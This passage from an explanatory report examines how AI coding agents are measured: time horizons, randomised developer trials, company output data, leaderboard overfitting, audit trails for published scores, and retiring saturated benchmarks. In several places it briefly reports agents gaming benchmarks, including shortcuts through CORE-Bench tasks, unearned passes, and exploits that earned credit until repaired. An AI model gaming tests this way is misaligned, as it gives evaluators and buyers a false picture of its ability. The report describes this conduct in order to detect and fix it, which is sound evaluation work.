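A horizon makes predictions that somebody can test. With a horizon of 40 hours and the β of 0.5 from the example above, an agent should complete about 78% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete its own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

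| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose quickly, as expected from the horizon, but were still well below the levels it implied. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's staff used several models and the task lengths are estimates. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

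Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the choice of curve can't explain such a large gap, because reasonable alternative curves in METR's March analysis changed recent models' 80% horizons by at most a factor of two.

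METR gives several reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and results in real work. The people it times are new to the code, so a task that takes them two hours might take the project's own developers much less. Its standard tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the results. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole, as maintainers do when they decide whether to merge a patch.

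The gap is wider still on tasks that call for judgment. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them lead its index of model ability.

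### Pricing tasks in dollars

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored agents by the prices of the jobs they completed. Its 1,488 jobs came from the freelance site Upwork and were worth $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In about half of them, the agent wrote code that had to pass tests that operated the whole application. In the others, it acted as a manager choosing among freelancers' proposals, and earned the full price if it made the same choice as the real manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most at launch, about $403,000.

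Prices have an advantage over researchers' estimates of difficulty because a client actually offered the money. But a total in dollars depends heavily on a few expensive jobs. The $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes. Also, more than half of the money was for choosing proposals, so an agent could earn a large sum without writing any code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the public coding jobs at launch. By February 2026, OpenAI reported 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, although it had revised the tasks in the meantime. Neither figure is a forecast of what agents could earn as freelancers, because the jobs were already finished and the agent didn't have to find a client, ask what the client wanted or return to fix complaints.

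### Randomised trials with developers

Time horizons and prices describe work that an agent does alone, but most companies want to know how much agents help their developers. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, broke large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Each developer worked both ways, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

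With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Their mistake is a reason to doubt surveys about productivity, which METR describes as cheap but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions.

The slowdown is compatible with the rising benchmark scores of the time, because these developers knew their projects well and had to meet the projects' standards, while a benchmark agent only has to pass the tests. The developers also used tools from early 2025, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

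Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended projects also seemed a poor fit for the study, even though AI might have helped more with them.

For example, suppose a team has 100 tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If developers withhold 40 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only 10 of those and the 50 others. The measured saving is then about 8%, even if the remaining tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

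This problem was more serious in METR's follow-up. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026, METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many more developers had declined to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger than measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up.

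Timing was another problem, because some developers now run several agents at once. If a developer supervises three tasks together for an hour, separate timers would record three hours of work and hide much of the benefit of working in parallel.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't choose work that suited them. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covers a single task and measures only the advantage of one model over another, but buyers often need that comparison.

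### Output inside companies

Companies' records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

Code review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

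Those figures imply about nine times as many pull requests with no human review (32% of 3.1, compared with 11% of 1). The steady reversion rate may therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that fewer people were looking for faults. It also excludes mistakes that developers fix with a new change.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared users of AI tools with similar developers in data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

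LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports an even wider gap from the same research, with 741% more code and 20% more releases. The paper's abstract gives a different figure for releases, but in both accounts the gains are smaller for finished software than for code.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and release it, and more code can't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If the two matter equally, a standard formula for output with that elasticity is

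*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is the human one, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays the same increases output by 24%. Even an unlimited *A* would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large improvement in coding can have a small effect on what a company delivers.

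Studies of this kind can mistake differences between people for effects of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Recently, another person reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from contributors it classes as fleet operators, compared with about 80% of pull requests written without AI. But in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, the rate for fleet operators was only about 50%. Comparing only the recent rates would therefore overstate the effect of AI, because much of the difference existed before.

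### Why output counts can mislead

A company that rewards developers for the number of pull requests they submit gives them a reason to make each one smaller. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests and reverts four. If the developers split every change in two, and each fault is confined to one half, the team submits 200 and still reverts four. Its output appears to double and its reversion rate falls from 4% to 2%, although the software is the same. If both halves of a faulty change must be reverted, the rate stays at 4%, and the team still appears to produce twice as much with no loss of quality.

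Lines of code are even easier to inflate, since agents can produce as many as they are asked for. Releases and projects are harder to fake, but a developer can still publish trivial updates. Customer use is closer to what a company wants, though it changes slowly and depends on marketing as well as code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as those measures.

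A company should choose the unit it will use to measure output before a trial begins, and avoid tying rewards to it. A requested feature or repair is a better unit than a pull request, because splitting the same code into more pull requests doesn't raise the count.

### Testing agents on a small scale

A company can start by replaying its own past tasks, which are also a good source of problems that models haven't seen. It should draw them at random from finished work, because picking only those with good tests would repeat one of the main biases of public benchmarks. For each task, it restores the code and the request as they were when the task began, runs each candidate system, and has an engineer record whether the result is usable and how many minutes it takes to correct.

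The company can then compare its own ranking with the public one. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six with three systems and one time in 24 with four, so a match among only three systems is weak evidence. A reversed order matters only if the gap is larger than the uncertainty in the company's own results.

A replay doesn't show how much time developers save in practice, so the next step is to randomise access to the tools. The company should

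- have developers commit to a list of tasks, with a time estimate for each, before anybody knows the assignments,
- compare two tools if people refuse to work without AI,
- count every assigned task in its original group, including those that developers abandon or finish with the other tool,
- randomise whole weeks instead of tasks if developers run several agents at once, and count the requests they complete,
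- include the time that reviewers spend.

Small trials can detect only large effects. Suppose task times vary around their estimates as much as METR's human times vary between people, a standard deviation of 0.78 on a logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving at the usual 5% threshold, the company would need

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 0.78 / 0.223)² ≈ 190

tasks in each group, where 0.223 is the size of a 20% saving on the same scale. Twenty developers who each finish two tasks a week would need almost ten weeks. If one tool halved the time, 20 tasks in each group would be enough.

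Measuring reversions and defects takes much larger samples because they are rare. Detecting a rise in the reversion rate from 4% to 6% would take about 1,900 changes in each group, so a small company that sees no rise has learned little. It can learn more from each change by waiting a fixed period, such as 90 days, then asking engineers to trace every serious fault to the change that caused it and estimate the hours spent on repairs. The engineers should not know which tool produced each change.

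## Publishing, maintaining and retiring a benchmark

A benchmark's owner has to decide how much of it to publish. Outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can see, but developers can train on the same material. The SWE-bench maintainers publish each system's result on every task, which let Liu and colleagues audit 254 submissions without running a model. The auditors had to leave out ten of the 22 submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with images, because the public files gave only the number of tasks solved.

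| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | Tasks, tests and results | Later models can train on the answers |
| Hidden set run by an independent body | Scores, and whatever the body lets auditors see | Each score gives developers some information about the tasks |
| Staged release | Old tasks in full, current ones only by score | The owner needs a steady supply of new tasks |
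| Internal benchmark | Nothing | The developer chooses the tasks and benefits from the score |

Releasing tasks in stages gives outsiders indirect evidence about the tasks they can't see. Suppose an owner has 400 secret tasks and publishes a random 100 every six months. If auditors find faults in 20 of the first 100, the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably between 13% and 29%. The owner can then look for the same faults in the 300 that are still hidden.

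Internal benchmarks are common in product launches. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe how it chose or checked the tasks and didn't test other companies' models. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores of this kind. An internal benchmark may be excellent, and its owner can sensibly use it to compare versions of a product, but a buyer can't tell whether the tasks are fair or whether the developer tuned the model to them.

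### How scores reveal a hidden set

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't fully protect them if developers can submit repeatedly. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem on the leaderboards of MS MARCO, a benchmark for search systems. Every submission leaks some information about the hidden data, and everyone can see the result before the next submission.

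Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.8 points above the agent's true level on average. Rerunning the winner would remove this error, but not the error that arises when a version happens to suit the benchmark's tasks and would do worse on others. Statisticians call this second error adaptive overfitting, because each new version depends on the scores of earlier ones.

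*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how far repeated submissions can inflate a leaderboard score in a contest to predict yes-or-no labels. The paper simulated an entrant who knows nothing about the labels, submits random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guesses appeared much better than chance on the 4,000 labels used for the public leaderboard, but were no better than chance on the other 8,000. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). A developer who keeps every harness change that raises a hidden score is doing something similar, more slowly and perhaps without realising it.

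### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. The leaderboard rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Here is an invented example with a margin of 2 points:

| Submission | Actual score on the hidden set | Score it has to beat | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
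| 1 | 61.2% | None | 62% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 60.4% | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 66% | 64% |

The developer can't tell that the second version did better than the third, so they can't build on a small accidental gain. After the first submission, the published score can rise fewer than 20 more times, however many versions the developer tries. Between rises the leaderboard shows the same score, so the developer's later choices can depend only on when the score rose and to what value. That limits how many different versions the feedback can lead to, and a large enough hidden set will measure all of them accurately.

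For *k* submissions and *n* tasks, the error of the published best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, so extra submissions raise the limit only slightly. But the proven limit is too loose to be useful for a coding benchmark. With 100 submissions to 500 tasks, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 40 points at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 250,000 tasks.

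Their experiments are more encouraging. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this result shows that the Ladder does little damage to a leaderboard that isn't being gamed. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from the simulation.

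The experiments used a version that sets the margin automatically, to the standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the previous best. If two agents disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the margin is √(0.10/500), or about 1.4 percentage points.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The hidden tasks are independent random draws from the kind of work the score describes. Tasks from the same repository are not.
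- A submission has fixed answers. An unchanged agent whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would beat its own earlier score by 2 points about one time in six. Averaging several runs reduces this problem.
- Each developer has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.
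- The developer learns nothing except the published score. An owner who also returns trajectories or a list of failed tasks gives away much more.

The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin. An owner could use it for frequent feedback during development, then score each finished system once on a separate set.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can also gain from repeated tests by publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The study covered 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Over the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

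Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could contribute to a score. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but publishing the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result on average, even when the models are the same. LMArena's objection to the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is stronger. In one passage, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20. LMArena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption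 about how much the variants differ. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

A fixed coding benchmark has no such correction because every later run uses the same tasks. Selecting the best of many versions could therefore do more lasting harm there than on Chatbot Arena, even if LMArena's estimate is right.

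The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Both sides could draw on the same evidence, since LMArena publishes its ranking code and data from the site.

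Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for instance to three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that LMArena's first public replies avoided the question of cherry-picking. He asked for a footnote on each leading score giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Coding benchmarks could easily add such a footnote, but a benchmark's owner can count only the runs it conducts. If the tasks are public, developers can also run them privately, and readers have to rely on the developer's word for those runs.

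### What a published score should carry

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the owner did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to internal benchmarks. He complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-Bench Pro but not the label it had given each task, so nobody else could recalculate scores excluding the broken tasks.

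Adding the run settings, the audit of passing runs and Willison's footnote gives this list for a published score:

1. The benchmark's version, the date, and the exact model, harness, effort setting and budget.
2. The result of every task, including crashes and tasks left out.
3. How people checked the tasks, how many they repaired or removed, and a label for each doubtful one.
4. Details that the tests require but the description omits.
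5. The checks for contamination, and what the agent could reach during the run.
6. The number of unearned passes found, the method used to find them, and how they affect the score.
7. The confidence interval, and the score on the cleanest tasks.
8. How many versions of the system the developer tried on this benchmark.
9. Who owns the benchmark, who paid for the run, and who had seen the tasks beforehand.

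An owner of secret tasks can publish most of this using code numbers instead of task names. The fourth item is an exception, because listing the hidden details would give away part of the answers. For that item, the owner could publish only the number of affected tasks and let an outside reviewer inspect those tasks in confidence.

### Versions, repairs and old scores

Benchmarks change as people find faults in them, so a score means little unless readers know which version it came from. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each version a permanent identifier and showing the version beside the benchmark's name wherever a score appears. Current practice falls well short of this. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the documents that seven laboratories published with 57 leading models.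 Only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness that the laboratory had used for its previous leading model.

Users find many of a benchmark's faults, so its owners should give them a public place to report faults and keep a record of what was done about each report. Dan and colleagues cite public reports, from both 2025 and 2026, of fixes leaking through SWE-Bench Pro's project history. When owners confirm a fault, they should post a warning on the leaderboard without waiting for the repair.

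Repairs can create new problems, so Luo and colleagues test each one in three ways. They replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it no longer earns credit, regrade honest solutions to confirm that they still pass, and give the repaired task to agents again. They then audit any new passes against the original standard. If no agent passes honestly, they don't yet consider the task ready for use.

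If only the verifier changed, a benchmark's owner can correct old scores by regrading saved patches. For example, the original SWE-Bench Pro verifier couldn't apply its hidden tests when an agent had edited a data file that the tests also changed. A total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed for this reason, and the repaired verifier has no such failures. If the task description changed, the agent has to run again, because it might have written a different patch for the new description. Owners should therefore save every patch and keep the old scores visible under the old version.

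Rerunning every old system would be expensive, and some models are no longer available. Dong and colleagues tried a cheaper method on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. They split the tasks into an "old" half and a harder "new" half and used the results of three reference agents to put both on one scale. The method came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of rerunning all the old models. It may work less well for bug fixes, which have only pass-or-fail results.

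### When the owner has a stake in the result

Laboratories and data companies own or fund many benchmarks because few others can afford to build and run them. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that a laboratory has little reason to retire a benchmark its models lead, and that the people who built the benchmark may want to protect their reputations. A laboratory has more reason to want a benchmark retired when a competitor leads it. OpenAI had sound reasons for withdrawing its support from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but readers shouldn't have to rely on the judgment of a company whose own models compete on those benchmarks.

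Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also owns SWE-Bench Pro. It could gain if developers bought data that resembled the benchmark, or if the benchmark exposed weaknesses that its data could fix. There is no evidence that Scale AI has used the benchmark in this way. However, a commercial owner can hire engineers for repairs on the scale of V2's, which a volunteer project might not manage. Outsiders can limit the risk from the conflict of interest by reviewing disputed tasks and rerunning a sample of the results. The owner can help by keeping the staff who write hidden tasks separate from those who sell data or train models.

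San Joaquin and colleagues would also let government agencies and industry panels publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using, including those abandoned by their creators. A benchmark's creators could appeal its listing to independent experts. An official list could end the use of a bad benchmark in safety decisions, but it would need frequent updates, because agents can saturate a benchmark within months.

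### The case for keeping a saturated benchmark

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues against replacing a benchmark as soon as the best systems reach its ceiling. The paper studies CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Once agents were doing well, their trajectories exposed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to reach these faults. A replacement would have brought undiscovered faults of its own, as happened when SWE-Bench Pro took over from SWE-Bench Verified.

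The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten, for a total of 39. One system solved all of them and several others solved 38, but the systems still differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than a version of GPT-5.4 with the same score. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses but got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks, so a user could solve more tasks by trying the second harness when the first failed.

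Nadgir and colleagues also ran a trial in which five of them reproduced results from 20 papers outside CORE-Bench. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent. The trial therefore supports measuring people's work directly more than it supports keeping the old tasks.

Dan and colleagues give four reasons to keep SWE-Bench Pro V2, on which the best system fails only four tasks:

- A near-perfect score on sound tasks shows that small gaps between the leaders don't reflect real differences in ability.
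- Many systems in use are smaller or cheaper than the leaders, and V2 still separates those.
- Comparisons of cost, speed and harnesses are more meaningful when every task is solvable and correctly graded.
- A company can run V2 after each update to its agent and investigate any failure on a task that other recent systems solve.

The last two reasons are the strongest, because neither depends on ranking the leaders. Contamination weakens the first of them, since V2 stops agents from looking up fixes but not from remembering them. Near-perfect scores therefore don't prove that the leaders could do equally well on new bugs. Liu and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Verified support the second. They found that 94% of the tasks separated at least one of the 134 submissions from another, but only 7% separated the top two. So a benchmark can be useless for choosing between two leading systems and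 still work well for comparing a wider group.

### Measuring more than pass or fail

Sometimes the owner of a saturated benchmark can make room for higher scores by changing how tasks are scored, without writing new ones. On ALE-Bench, the official contest scores divide the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether each run reached the median human contestant's score, all ten fell into one group. When they required the contest winner's score instead, the ten models split into two groups, but 89% of earlier models scored zero on every task.

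Dong and colleagues therefore propose a graded score. A run that fails the basic tests gets zero, and any other run gets

*s* = min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*<sub>base</sub>) / log(*J*<sub>ref</sub>/*J*<sub>base</sub>))),

where *J* is a measured quantity such as running time, *J*<sub>base</sub> is its value for a simple baseline, and *J*<sub>ref</sub> is its value for a good human solution. If the baseline takes 80 seconds, the human program 20 and the agent's program 10, the agent scores log(1/8)/log(1/4), or 1.5. The upper limit of 3 stops one unusual task from dominating the average.

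This works only when more of something is clearly better. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 already measure a quantity but reduce it to pass or fail. In one of these, Claude Opus 5's programs typically ran 10.9 times as fast as the original and two other models' programs ran 1.3 times as fast, yet all three models passed on every run. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. For most bug fixes, benchmark owners would have to grade something else, such as cost or code quality.

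### When to retire it

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the owner removes or repairs the bad parts. Leaked answers and faulty tests may need only partial retirement, while tasks that no longer resemble real work usually call for full retirement. Several signs suggest that a coding benchmark should at least stop ranking the leading systems:

- Errors in the tests are larger than the gaps between neighbours. On SWE-bench Verified, according to Dong and colleagues, the share of passing patches that stronger tests rejected varied by about 2 points from one system to another, while neighbours were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.
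- Most of the leaders' remaining failures come from faulty tasks, and repairing those leaves almost no failures.
- Models can reproduce the answers, and their scores fall on new tasks of similar difficulty.
- The ranking no longer matches results on fresh tasks or in real work.
- Nobody answers defect reports or has the money to repair the tasks.

The owner should announce the benchmark's retirement on the leaderboard and wherever people download the tasks. San Joaquin and colleagues want the notice to explain the reasons, name a replacement if there is one, and tell readers how to interpret old scores. It could also list remaining uses, such as testing software updates. They advise planning for retirement when building the benchmark, including where to archive the data and who will answer later questions about it.
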